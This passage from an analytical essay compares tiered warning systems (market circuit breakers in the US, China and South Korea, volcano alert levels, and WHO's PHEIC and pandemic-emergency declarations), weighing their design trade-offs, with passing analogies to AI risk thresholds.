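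CME had already raised its overnight limit on falls in S&P 500 futures from 5% to 7% in October 2020. The futures had hit the 5% limit before the halts on 9, 12 and 16 March, so traders could see that the market would open sharply lower, but not whether it would open beyond the 7% trigger. CME also now reopens futures trading five minutes before a halt in shares ends, so that traders have a price to go by.

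Levels 2 and 3 appear never to have halted trading under the present rule. All four halts in March 2020 were at Level 1, and the largest daily falls of 2025 and 2026 were too small to trigger even that level. finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026) gives the loss as nearly 6% on 4 April 2025 and 4.36% on 5 November 2026. Level 3, the most drastic level, has been used only in exercises, as has the General Emergency at US nuclear plants.

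### Whether a limit attracts the price

A halt can influence people before it happens. If investors expect the market to stop, some may sell early while they still can, and their sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt, which is known as the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that a circuit breaker could make price swings worse by making traders act sooner than they otherwise would.

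An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares may have to sell some of them to repay it. If she expects the market to stay open all afternoon, she can wait for a better price. If it is likely to close in ten minutes, she sells immediately, because waiting could leave her with the shares and the debt overnight while bad news accumulates. Her sale brings the closure nearer for everyone else. AI developers who expected a pause might rush their work for a similar reason.

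In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) modeled a market in which investors trade to share risk. In their model, adding a circuit breaker tended to lower the share price and make it more volatile, which made a halt more likely even without panic among investors. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) predict that as the market nears the limit, volatility rises sharply, trading surges, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. They report that real data support these predictions.

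According to a version of the paper's abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), investors as a group may gain or lose from circuit breakers, depending on why they trade. A halt can prevent useful trades between people who want to share risk, but it can also interrupt irrational speculation.

The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It was responding to an SEC advisory subcommittee, which in 2016 had suggested raising Level 1 to 10%, partly because of evidence from China. The group pointed out that on 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%. On the four days with halts, the index kept falling after trading resumed but never reached 13%. The group inferred that prices had settled at levels unrelated to either trigger.

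That argument leaves out the most important part of the theory, how people behave just before a halt. On three of the four days, much of the selling happened overnight, so there was almost no approach to the limit to study. The index fell gradually during the day only on 18 March, over about two hours. The World Federation of Exchanges studied behavior before the halts more directly and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before them. This is better evidence against a magnet effect, though it conflicts with Chen and colleagues' findings and still comes from only four events.

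Neither study can settle what would happen near Level 3. After a 15-minute halt, an investor who failed to sell can try again the same morning, but after a Level 3 closure she has to wait until the next day. The MWCB Working Group had no data on market declines approaching 20%, so it drew no conclusion about them.

### China's two steps in January 2016

China's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

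Monday 4 January was the first trading day under the rule. The index fell 5% in the early afternoon, and the exchanges halted trading. Within minutes of the reopening, the loss had reached 7%, and the exchanges closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January the same sequence began soon after the opening, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

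Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the model, told MIT Sloan, "It was clearly not a successful experiment," but added that the cause was an open question. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied prices and trading on the two days and also judged the circuit breakers a failure.

The narrow gap between China's two levels is an obvious possible cause. With an index at 5,000, China's first halt would have come at 4,750, and the market would have closed for the day at 4,650, 100 points lower. Under the US rule, the first halt comes at 4,650 and the closure at 4,000, 650 points lower. The distance from the first halt to the closure therefore matters more than the distance between one level and the next.

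| Rule | First halt | Second level | Closure for the day | First halt to closure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 7.1%, because it was after 3 p.m. | 2.6 |
| US since 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% | 13 |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 7% | 2 |

The first halt on 4 January also gave investors 15 minutes to realise how near the closure was. Anyone who urgently needed to sell had an incentive to do so as soon as the market reopened, so a halt meant to calm investors may have made them rush to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such price spirals to a bank run, in which customers withdraw money because they expect others to. Circuit breakers are the usual defence against market runs, but the paper notes that it is often unclear how best to design them.

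A narrow gap between levels would produce more closures even without a magnet effect. Suppose the index has fallen 5% and moves randomly for the rest of the day, with no tendency to rise or fall and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance that it will fall at least *d* points further before the close is 2Φ(−*d*/3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 50% for a gap of 2 points and about 5% for a gap of 6 points, as between the first two US levels. Under these assumptions, the index would have reached China's second level after about half of first halts, even if every investor had ignored that level.

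The speed of the second falls is harder to attribute to chance, because random movements of that size would rarely cover 2 points in a few minutes. That makes a rush to sell more plausible, although orders that built up during the halt could also have moved the price quickly.

Other explanations have nothing to do with the rule. China had just published weak manufacturing figures, its currency was losing value, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares fell much further later that month, after the regulator suspended the circuit breaker. The rule was also new. US traders questioned the morning halts after the first one in March 2020 but got used to them over the next two weeks, which Chinese traders had no chance to do.

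Two days of trading are too few to separate these causes. The best comparison is the US market in October 1997, when a small gap between halt levels also led to closure and the second fall also came soon after reopening. The traders, regulators and news were different, which makes the design a more likely contributor in both cases. In March 2020, when the US levels were much further apart, none of the four halts led to a second one the same day, despite severe selling. The small gap probably made the Chinese closures more likely and faster, but investors would have had good reason to sell under any rule.

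Basing halts on the market's volatility instead of how far the price has fallen might reduce the incentive to rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a mathematical study, finds that such halts weaken the magnet effect. But traders would find it harder to see a halt coming, and US market participants cited familiarity and simplicity among their reasons for keeping the present rule.

### South Korea's wider gap in 2026

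South Korea has repeatedly tested more widely spaced levels, set at falls of 8%, 15% and 20% (Lee, *‘Black Thursday’ as KOSPI and KOSDAQ plunge 8%*). The fall has to last for a minute before Level 1 takes effect, so a momentary dip doesn't stop the market. Trading then halts for 20 minutes, and only Level 3 ends trading for the day.

On 6 November 2026 the KOSPI, the main Korean index, triggered its eleventh halt of the year and its seventeenth ever, according to Yonhap's *KOSPI trading resumes after 20-minute halt*. It was down 8.52% when trading stopped and 8.55% a few minutes after trading resumed. Goldman and Towfighi (2026) reported in *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off* that the index had fallen 10% on 23 June. That fall was 5 points short of Korea's Level 2, but it would have closed the market for the day if Korea had used China's spacing, with closure 2 points below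 the first halt.

These cases show that a first halt doesn't always set off a rush to the next level, at least when that level is far away, but they don't show that the halts helped. Eleven halts in less than a year also suggest that a fixed percentage threshold can become too sensitive if the market grows more volatile after the exchange sets it.

Korea also has a step below the full halt. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index stay down at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares, for five minutes while other trading continues. Yonhap's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes one such pause on 20 November. On 15 October the exchange imposed this restriction at 9:07 a.m., about three and a half hours before the KOSPI reached Level 1. On 6 November the full halt began less than four minutes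 after the 9 a.m. opening, so a five-minute pause in program trading could not have finished first.

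## Volcano alert levels: warning in steps when the signs are ambiguous

A stock exchange can tie a trading halt to the fall in an index, but volcanologists have no single number to base an alert level on. They watch several signs of what is happening underground, work out together what the signs mean, and choose a level. The same signs can come before an eruption or fade away without one, so volcanologists often have to choose before they know which will happen.

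### What the instruments can and cannot show

Rising magma, or molten rock, cracks the rock around it, which causes earthquakes. It also makes the ground swell, which satellite positioning stations and tiltmeters can measure, and releases gases such as sulphur dioxide. When these signs rise above a volcano's usual background level, volcanologists call it unrest.

Magma often stalls on the way up, and the warning signs then die down. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) write in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* that a volcano with a sealed vent may go through several episodes of unrest before one ends in an eruption, because the magma has to reopen a path through solid rock. Steam-driven eruptions, which happen when hot rock or gas meets groundwater, can come with few or no detectable signs beforehand. Such eruptions killed hikers at Ontake in Japan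 in 2014 and tourists at Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019.

Forecasts are best for volcanoes that erupt repeatedly in a similar way. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) reports that scientists at Mount St. Helens in the US accurately warned of 19 out of 21 explosions between 1980 and 1986, some as much as three weeks ahead. Scientists get that much practice at few volcanoes. In an interview for *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011), one scientist compared forecasting eruptions to predicting heart attacks. Doctors may know what share of people will have one by a certain age, but they can't say when a particular patient will.

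### Three schemes

Countries use their levels for different purposes. Some mainly report what the volcano is doing, while others tell people how to respond.

| Scheme | Levels, from lowest to highest | Reports activity? | Forecasts it? | Prescribes public action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, for people on the ground | Normal, Advisory, Watch, Warning | Yes | Partly, at Watch and Warning | No |
| US, for aviation | Green, Yellow, Orange, Red | Yes, with a focus on ash | Partly, at Orange and Red | No |
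| New Zealand | 0 to 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The US Geological Survey (USGS) adopted its present scheme in 2006. Advisory means unrest above the usual background. Warning means that a hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected. Watch, the level between them, means either that unrest has made an eruption more likely or that an eruption has begun but poses little danger, so people can't tell from the level alone whether the volcano is erupting.

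The aviation colours date from the eruption of Redoubt, in Alaska, in December 1989. A Boeing 747 flew into the ash, lost power in all four engines and glided down 4 kilometres before the crew restarted them about a kilometre above the nearby peaks. The head of the new Alaska Volcano Observatory suggested a simple four-colour code. His colleagues, who specialised in different hazards, expanded it into a grid of six rows and six columns, then went back to four colours. The code is now the international standard. The colour usually changes with the ground alert level, but a lava flow heading for houses could justify Warning on the ground and only Orange in the air if it produced little ash.

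On New Zealand's volcano alert scale, level 0 means no unrest, 1 means minor unrest and 2 means moderate to heightened unrest. Levels 3, 4 and 5 are for minor, moderate and major eruptions. GNS Science, which monitors the volcanoes, introduced this version in July 2014 after a review. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (Potter, Jolly and colleagues, 2014) describes the review, for which the researchers interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the levels, such as emergency managers, and spent three years observing the meetings where scientists set the level.

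The main addition was the second level of unrest. The old scheme had only one for frequently active volcanoes, so staff who thought an eruption was becoming likely had no higher level to use until it started. Users made their most important decisions before an eruption, so they found the unrest levels more helpful than the eruption levels. A scheme with five eruption levels and only one unrest level would give people little time to prepare.

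Many interviewees also wanted the levels to include a forecast. GNS Science left forecasts out because each one would need a timeframe, and no single wording would suit every volcano. It puts them in written bulletins instead. But some users told Potter and colleagues that they often didn't read a bulletin if the level hadn't changed, so they could miss a forecast of an imminent eruption issued without a change in level.

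Japan's levels come with instructions, so residents don't have to work out what "moderate unrest" means for them. Level 1 is a reminder that the volcano is active. At level 2 people should keep away from the crater, and at level 3 from the mountain. At level 4, elderly people and others who need more time leave the threatened residential areas while everyone else there prepares to leave, and at level 5 everyone there evacuates. When the Japan Meteorological Agency sets the level, its scientists therefore have to consider what people should do as well as what the volcano is doing.

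A country can also use more levels for officials than for the public. At Popocatépetl in Mexico, emergency managers have seven levels, while the public sees only green, yellow and red. This lets managers prepare in small steps without asking residents to learn distinctions that wouldn't change what residents do.

Under the US scheme, for example, the Alaska Volcano Observatory raised the level for Mount Spurr, a volcano west of Anchorage, from Normal to Advisory in October 2024, after earthquakes increased and the ground swelled. In March 2025, after measuring much more gas, it announced that an eruption was likely within weeks or months, though not certain. It kept the level at Advisory because it saw no sign that an eruption was imminent. Later that spring it judged an eruption less likely and again left the level unchanged, so the level alone showed neither change in the forecast.

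### How often the levels were right

Winson and colleagues checked how well alert levels had anticipated eruptions around the world. They started with 291 eruptions at 133 volcanoes, then removed cases with incomplete records and volcanoes that had erupted continuously for more than ten years. That left 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. Italy and Iceland are missing because they didn't publish levels or the researchers couldn't obtain them.

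For each eruption, the researchers tracked the alert level from 30 days before the start until the end, and put the case into one of five categories.

| Category | What scientists did with the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Left it unchanged before and during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | First raised it after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
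| Almost | Raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

The researchers counted both "almost" and "timely" as correct, which gives a success rate of 19%. This standard is generous, since an alert raised only one step above the background level before a violent eruption could still count as a success. That makes sense if the one-step rise led people to prepare, but the researchers didn't examine how anyone responded.

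In a sixth category, unrest without an eruption, scientists raised the level and later lowered it, and no eruption followed within 30 days. These cases made up a third of all alerts. The researchers counted all of them as correct because the volcano had shown unrest, and on that basis 55% of alerts were appropriate.

The 55% figure leaves out missed eruptions, because scientists issued no alert for them. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 38%. The 55% figure also doesn't count an alert as a false alarm if there was real unrest. That is fair if an alert level only reports activity. But if officials evacuated thousands of people because of an alert and no eruption followed, those people would probably consider it a false alarm.

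Timely warnings were more common at closed-vent volcanoes than at open-vent ones. Open-vent volcanoes erupt often, usually on a small scale, and tend to release gas continuously, while closed-vent volcanoes may be quiet for decades or centuries. Scientists raised the level in time, at least partly, for 29% of eruptions at closed vents and 15% at open ones. They missed 22% of eruptions at closed vents and 43% at open ones. Magma has to break through rock at a closed vent, which produces stronger signs. But 42% of alerts at closed vents were for unrest that did not lead to an eruption, compared with 28% at open vents.

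Larger eruptions were easier to anticipate. Among the 154 eruptions rated 2 or below on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), a scale of eruption size, only 3% of alerts were timely, compared with 12% among the 34 rated 3. For all eruptions rated 3 or above, the success rate was about 30%, including the "almost" cases. Only six were rated 4 or higher, too few to show how well scientists anticipate the eruptions that matter most.

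More instruments also seem to help, up to a point. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, scientists raised the alert level in time for 14% of eruptions. With three or four, along with satellite positioning and gas measurements, the figure was 43%. It was about 50% at the best-equipped volcanoes, but there were only four of these. The study used the most recent information on equipment, so some volcanoes may have had fewer instruments when they erupted.

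Winson and colleagues concluded that observatories should raise levels more freely, because they found 151 missed or late warnings and only five premature ones. But "premature" covers only warnings that scientists withdrew before an eruption came. Unnecessary warnings were more often for unrest that never led to an eruption. Those are in the sixth category, which the percentages suggest contained nearly 60 cases. Scientists probably should act sooner at many volcanoes, but how much sooner depends on how much harm the extra alerts would do, which the study didn't measure.

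### How scientists choose a level

The USGS tells its scientists to set the alert level according to volcanic activity alone, but Fearnley found that they considered much more. Between 2007 and 2009 she conducted 93 interviews with staff at the five US observatories and with people who relied on them, including emergency managers, aviation officials and park managers. Nearly all the scientists mentioned the risk to people when describing how they chose a level.

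In 2008 she attended a meeting about Mount St. Helens, which had been quiet for a while. Each group of specialists presented its data and interpretation, then everyone discussed what the volcano was doing. Nobody used a formal probability model. Many thought the volcano was no longer active, but some of the data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge kept the level at Advisory and planned to look again in a month.

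The scientists knew that changing the alert level had consequences. At Orange or Red, many airlines fly around the volcano, which uses extra fuel. At Watch, the observatory must have staff monitoring the volcano around the clock. Some erupting volcanoes stayed below Orange because staff saw no serious threat to aircraft. One scientist said that the observatory might ignore a small burst of activity but have to respond to an identical one if a pilot reported it. At Long Valley in California, political pressure led to several changes in the alert system during the 1980s and 1990s.

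The scientists also disagreed about how much evidence they needed. Some thought that an unusual reading justified Yellow, even if nothing came of it. Others preferred to wait until they were confident, because a mistaken alert could damage their credibility. The scientists tended to raise levels faster than they lowered them. At the Cascades observatory, staff went on alert internally before they raised the public level, and relaxed internally before they lowered it.

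When observatories waited for certainty, they frustrated the people who needed the warnings. An alert is a formal warning under US law, and several users said this discouraged observatories from issuing one early. A Forest Service official recalled state emergency managers and others debating the wording of a statement in 2004, when people only needed to know that something had changed. Phone calls helped because scientists could describe their doubts without issuing a formal warning. AI developers could face a similar problem if raising a risk level automatically delayed a product. Staff would have a reason to wait for proof, and colleagues would hear about the concern late.

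In one country with many people living near volcanoes, Winson and colleagues found a success rate of 45% for volcanoes with more than a million people within 30 kilometres, and about 21% for the others. They took this as a sign that scientists there too set levels with the local population in mind. Volcanoes near cities may also have better instruments, which would produce the same pattern.

A clearer case is Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013. Ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres, but the volcano agency held back the highest level because the eruption posed little danger to people on the ground. It waited until a lava dome seemed likely to collapse, to avoid triggering evacuations too soon. The delay may have been right as a decision about evacuation, even though it made the alert level a late report of the volcano's activity.

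### One national standard or several local ones

Before 2006, US observatories used different alert schemes designed for their own volcanoes. A common standard is easier to learn and less likely to cause confusion, because federal agencies deal with several observatories and pilots cross regions in a single flight.

The same word can still mean different things in different places. Fearnley and Beaven describe a pilot who flew from Alaska to Hawaii while Kilauea was at Orange. In Alaska, Orange had usually meant that a volcano might soon erupt and produce ash, so the pilot expected to be diverted, but landed normally. Kilauea was erupting, but with so little ash that it affected only low flights close to the volcano. It had been erupting for so long that people living nearby had got used to Orange and might not have noticed if the danger increased.

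A national scale can also leave out local hazards. The US levels describe eruptions and the unrest before them, but mudflows, volcanic gas and hot-water explosions can injure people without an eruption. Observatories have set up separate warnings for some of these, including sulphur dioxide in Hawaii and mudflows in the Cascades. Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues concluded in *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)* that social, political and economic pressures had driven the US standard more than the scientific needs of each region. They accepted that a national scheme would continue, and recommended making it flexible enough for observatories to adapt.

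New Zealand had stronger reasons to standardise. It has one volcano observatory, and many of the same officials would respond to an eruption anywhere in the country. Its old scheme had separate definitions for frequently active and reawakening volcanoes, so two volcanoes could have the same alert number but different levels of activity. Most of the people Potter and colleagues interviewed wanted to avoid too many systems.

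The new scale rates every volcano by its activity, which makes it simple but can hide differences in danger. Auckland, a city of 1.4 million people, lies on a volcanic field that will probably never produce an eruption large enough for level 5. A level 3 eruption there could threaten far more people than a level 5 eruption on an uninhabited island. Basing levels on risk would solve this, but 17 scientists and users ranked that design last of five, apparently because risk is so hard to estimate. Officials in Auckland therefore need their own plan for what to do at each level.

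### Levels or probabilities

Papale, an Italian volcanologist, proposed in 2017 that scientists stop using alert levels to communicate danger, at least where a volcano threatens a city. He argues that a volcano changes continuously, and nothing underground corresponds to the step from Yellow to Orange. The step matters only because people act differently when it happens. A scientist who raises the level is therefore deciding to set off closures, evacuations or other measures, even if the official scheme contains no instructions. Papale thinks people with a political mandate should make such decisions.

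He also thinks that levels suggest more predictive skill than anyone has. Their definitions often use words such as "slight", "elevated" or "imminent", so scientists must decide where one level ends and the next begins. The public sees a single colour and may assume that the scientists know the volcano's condition and what will follow, when the scientists may have argued for hours and remained unsure.

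Under his alternative, scientists would publish the probability of each important outcome and its uncertainty, and update both with new data. They could estimate these probabilities with an event tree, which divides the question into stages. Suppose there is a 60% chance that rising magma is causing the unrest and, if it is, a 20% chance that the magma will erupt within a week. The chance of a magmatic eruption that week is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. If new gas measurements raised the first figure to 90%, the result would rise to 18%.

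Officials would decide beforehand what to do at each probability, comparing the cost of acting with the expected losses from waiting. A city might move hospital patients at 10% and evacuate everyone at 20%. Both figures could easily fall within Watch on the US scale, so the mayor couldn't know from the alert level alone when to act. Officials could still announce their own alert levels, as long as they chose the thresholds and took responsibility for them. Papale also accepts simple levels where precautions cost little, such as flying a plane around an ash cloud.

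Fearnley and Beaven reply that this division of labour wouldn't work in practice. Officials said they needed simple information quickly, even when the scientists were unsure. Many treated the level as a measure of urgency and used it to decide how many staff to call in and how closely to follow the updates. A single colour can serve a park manager, a police chief and a television station, and anyone who needs more detail can phone the observatory.

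Some US scientists also doubted the probabilities themselves. Each volcano behaves differently, and many have too few recorded eruptions for a reliable calculation, so a probability may depend heavily on expert opinion. One scientist objected that users wouldn't learn how uncertain the figure was. Papale's proposal partly addresses this by including the uncertainty in what is published, but a mayor would still have to decide how to act on a probability between 5% and 40%.

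Both sides agree that scientists shouldn't make political decisions alone, but they differ over how far to separate the roles of scientists and officials. Fearnley and Beaven want the two groups to work through decisions together, since scientists can't know which information is useful unless they understand the decisions officials face. They point out that Papale works at an institute that focuses on research, whereas the USGS has a duty to serve the public. Their own interviews all come from the US, so each side may be drawing on what suits its own institution.

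Papale's case is strongest for a large city, where an evacuation is expensive and officials need to know whether the chance of an eruption is 5% or 50%. It is weaker in a fast-moving crisis at a volcano with few instruments, because a precise probability may take longer to work out than a level and be no more accurate. Neither side has shown that its approach leads to better evacuations. Officials who use probabilities still need steps, because they have to act at some figure, but probabilities make it easier to see who chose that figure and why.

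Scientists can publish both, as they did in a limited way at Spurr by putting a verbal forecast alongside the level, but it is hard to get people to read beyond the colour. Fearnley and Beaven suggest replacing volcano levels with awareness levels, which would explicitly show how much attention a situation needs and prompt users to contact the scientists. Many officials already use the colours this way, and scientists could raise a level without claiming to know that an eruption was coming.

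## World Health Organization alerts: a yes-or-no declaration that gained a second level

Volcano observatories can choose among several alert levels while they wait for clearer signs. The World Health Organization (WHO) long had only one formal alarm for an outbreak that might cross borders, so its head could only decide whether or not to declare an emergency. The exception was influenza, which had its own six-step scale until WHO replaced it in 2013. Since September 2025 WHO has had a second alarm, which its members placed above the first, although critics had mostly complained that the first was declared too late.

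### What a declaration does

WHO's older alarm is the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. WHO's members rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the 2003 SARS epidemic, to cover any event that could spread disease internationally. The new version took effect on 15 June 2007, according to the *Progress Report on Technical Matters* (2009) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

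When a government notices something worrying, its health officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a PHEIC. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives three criteria. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of the criteria has a numerical threshold, so two experts can look at the same case counts and disagree.

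The Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC, with advice from an emergency committee of outside experts. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although the committee had not reached agreement. If the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can also declare a PHEIC first and consult the committee afterwards on what to recommend.

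A declaration mainly brings attention, money and political pressure. It also allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, but the Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless WHO renews them. WHO can't close an airport, reopen a border or make a government test anyone. Countries' binding duties, such as reporting events and maintaining surveillance, apply whether or not there is a PHEIC.

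Under a single yes-or-no declaration, the advice can vary a good deal between countries. For an Ebola outbreak in 2026, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sorted countries into three groups by risk. The two countries with cases were to investigate every suspicious report within 24 hours, monitor patients' contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. Their neighbours were to set up rapid response teams and rehearse their response. All other countries were mainly to inform travellers and prepare to detect imported cases.

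### Influenza phases that measured spread

WHO revised its influenza scale in 2009, shortly before applying it to a new virus. The phases depended on where a virus was and how easily it spread between people.

| Phase | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people |
| 3 | People have fallen ill singly or in small clusters, but the virus does not spread well enough between them to sustain an outbreak |
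| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | It does so in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It also causes community outbreaks in a second WHO region |

Phase 4 meant a pandemic had become much more likely, though not certain. At phase 5, most countries would have no cases yet but little time left to finish their plans.

WHO declared a PHEIC over H1N1, or swine flu, on 25 April 2009. It moved to phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 on 29 April and phase 6 about six weeks later, on 11 June. By then 74 countries had reported over 27,000 cases and 141 deaths, according to WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009), which called the pandemic moderate in severity. The next day, WHO (2009) explained that phase 6 "is not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous".

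Many people took the highest number on the scale to mean the highest danger. Medical Xpress (2013) describes panic-buying of vaccines, followed by anger when the virus proved much milder than expected and governments had millions of unused doses. WHO's guidance listed WHO and national actions for phases 5 and 6 together, but several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. Moving from phase 5 to phase 6 therefore had large consequences that WHO had not built into the scale.

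A dispute over wording made things worse. Before the declaration, WHO had removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page describing influenza pandemics. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, later cited the change as evidence that WHO had loosened its definition so it could declare a pandemic. But WHO's formal criteria for each phase were based on spread and had not required a particular number of deaths.

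WHO had a practical reason to rely on spread, because severity is hard to measure early. Suppose doctors have found 100 patients, all in hospital, and five have died, so the death rate looks like 5%. If another 2,000 people had mild cases and never saw a doctor, the true rate is about 0.24%. Laboratories can confirm that a virus has reached a second region long before anyone can count the mild cases. The phases therefore had triggers that officials could observe, but those triggers did not measure severity, which governments most needed to know. A limit on the compute used to train an AI model has a similar weakness, since compute is much easier to measure than danger.

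In March 2011 a review committee told WHO to simplify its description of a pandemic. In June 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with guidance that one of its experts, quoted by Medical Xpress, called "very much risk-based". WHO kept four broad global phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) but told countries to act on their own assessment of local risk, so a country with no cases would no longer have to follow the same phase number as one with full hospitals.

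### Late for Ebola, unheeded for COVID-19

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and WHO declared a PHEIC on 8 August. By then the virus was spreading very rapidly in three countries and had killed nearly 1,000 people, according to TRT World's *Ebola outbreak in DRC declared a global health emergency*. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000. WHO had delayed the declaration partly because it feared angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

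WHO was slow again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where an Ebola outbreak began in August 2018. The emergency committee declined three times to recommend a declaration, once after the virus had crossed into Uganda. WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people on the Rwandan border. By then, more than 1,600 people had died. The criteria require only a risk of international spread, and experts told TRT World that the outbreak had met those criteria long before the declaration.

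With COVID-19 the delay was much shorter. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration because the choice was all or nothing, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. The committee met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC that day, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

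An independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, reviewed the response in 2021. It found that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020, eight days before the declaration. It was more critical of the weeks after the declaration, when many governments waited to see how the virus would develop, and it called February a lost month.

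WHO had nothing stronger to declare during that month. WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* describes the PHEIC as the highest alarm then available under international law. On 11 March the Director-General began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the Regulations at the time. Many governments brought in strict measures only around then.

The second delay probably mattered more. As a rough calculation, if cases doubled every six days, they would grow about 2.5-fold in the eight days before the declaration and more than 100-fold in the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March. Real growth varied between countries, and an earlier alarm might have changed it. But declaring the emergency a week earlier would have achieved little if governments had then waited just as long to act.

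### The proposal for a level below

The Stocking panel suggested an intermediate level that would involve other countries earlier in a crisis. In 2016 another review committee proposed calling it an International Public Health Alert. WHO could have used such an alert in the spring of 2014 to get money and experts to West Africa and to have neighbouring countries check their laboratories, without first deciding whether the outbreak was an international emergency.

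By early 2023 the idea had reached formal negotiations. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) lists governments' proposed amendments to the Regulations alongside a review committee's technical recommendations. A US proposal would have let the Director-General issue an intermediate alert about an event that fell short of a PHEIC but still needed international attention.

One objection is that WHO doesn't need a new level to do any of this. It already publishes outbreak notices, sends experts and releases emergency money without declaring a PHEIC. Another review committee, which looked at COVID-19 in 2021, preferred to add a new kind of outbreak notice that would tell countries how to respond to an event that did not yet qualify as a PHEIC.

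An intermediate alert could also delay the full declaration. The divided committee of January 2020 would very likely have chosen it as a compromise. Countries would have gained an extra week of warning if they had acted on it, but the committee might also have found it easier to put off declaring a PHEIC on 30 January. A lower level gains time only if its trigger comes early and people respond to it.

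An intermediate alert could also lead foreign governments to restrict travel and trade, for example by banning flights, which would give a country with an outbreak a reason to conceal it even sooner. Advocates can reply that a milder label should cause less alarm, but WHO cannot ensure that it does. The risk of concealment seems the most serious objection, because every alert level depends on countries reporting what they find.

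The countries negotiating the amendments did not include an intermediate alert in the final text.

### The pandemic emergency

They added a higher level instead, which they called a pandemic emergency. Under the amended text, a PHEIC becomes one if a communicable disease causes it and it meets all four of these conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
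- It is exceeding those countries' capacity to provide health care, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The definition of a pandemic emergency covers forecasts as well as present conditions, so WHO doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up. It also accounts for the harm a disease does, which the influenza phases did not. A new virus that spread everywhere but caused only mild illness would meet the first condition but probably not the second. Every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, but the definition doesn't require an outbreak to spend time at the lower level first.

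WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. Changes to the Regulations take effect automatically for every country that doesn't object by a deadline, which for most was 19 July 2025. The new text came into force on 19 September 2025 for the countries in that group that hadn't objected. Four countries that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had until March 2026 to object. If they didn't, the new text was due to take effect for them that September.

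The United States formally rejected the amendments. A few other countries, including Italy, did the same, mainly to assert their sovereignty over health policy. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, called the rejections misguided. The rejections have little effect on emergency declarations, because the Director-General can still declare a pandemic emergency and no country has to follow the recommendations that come with it.

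So far the new level has added few actions of its own. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) says it encourages countries to take protective measures, which a PHEIC already did. The amendments' provisions on access to vaccines, medicines and other health products apply to any PHEIC.

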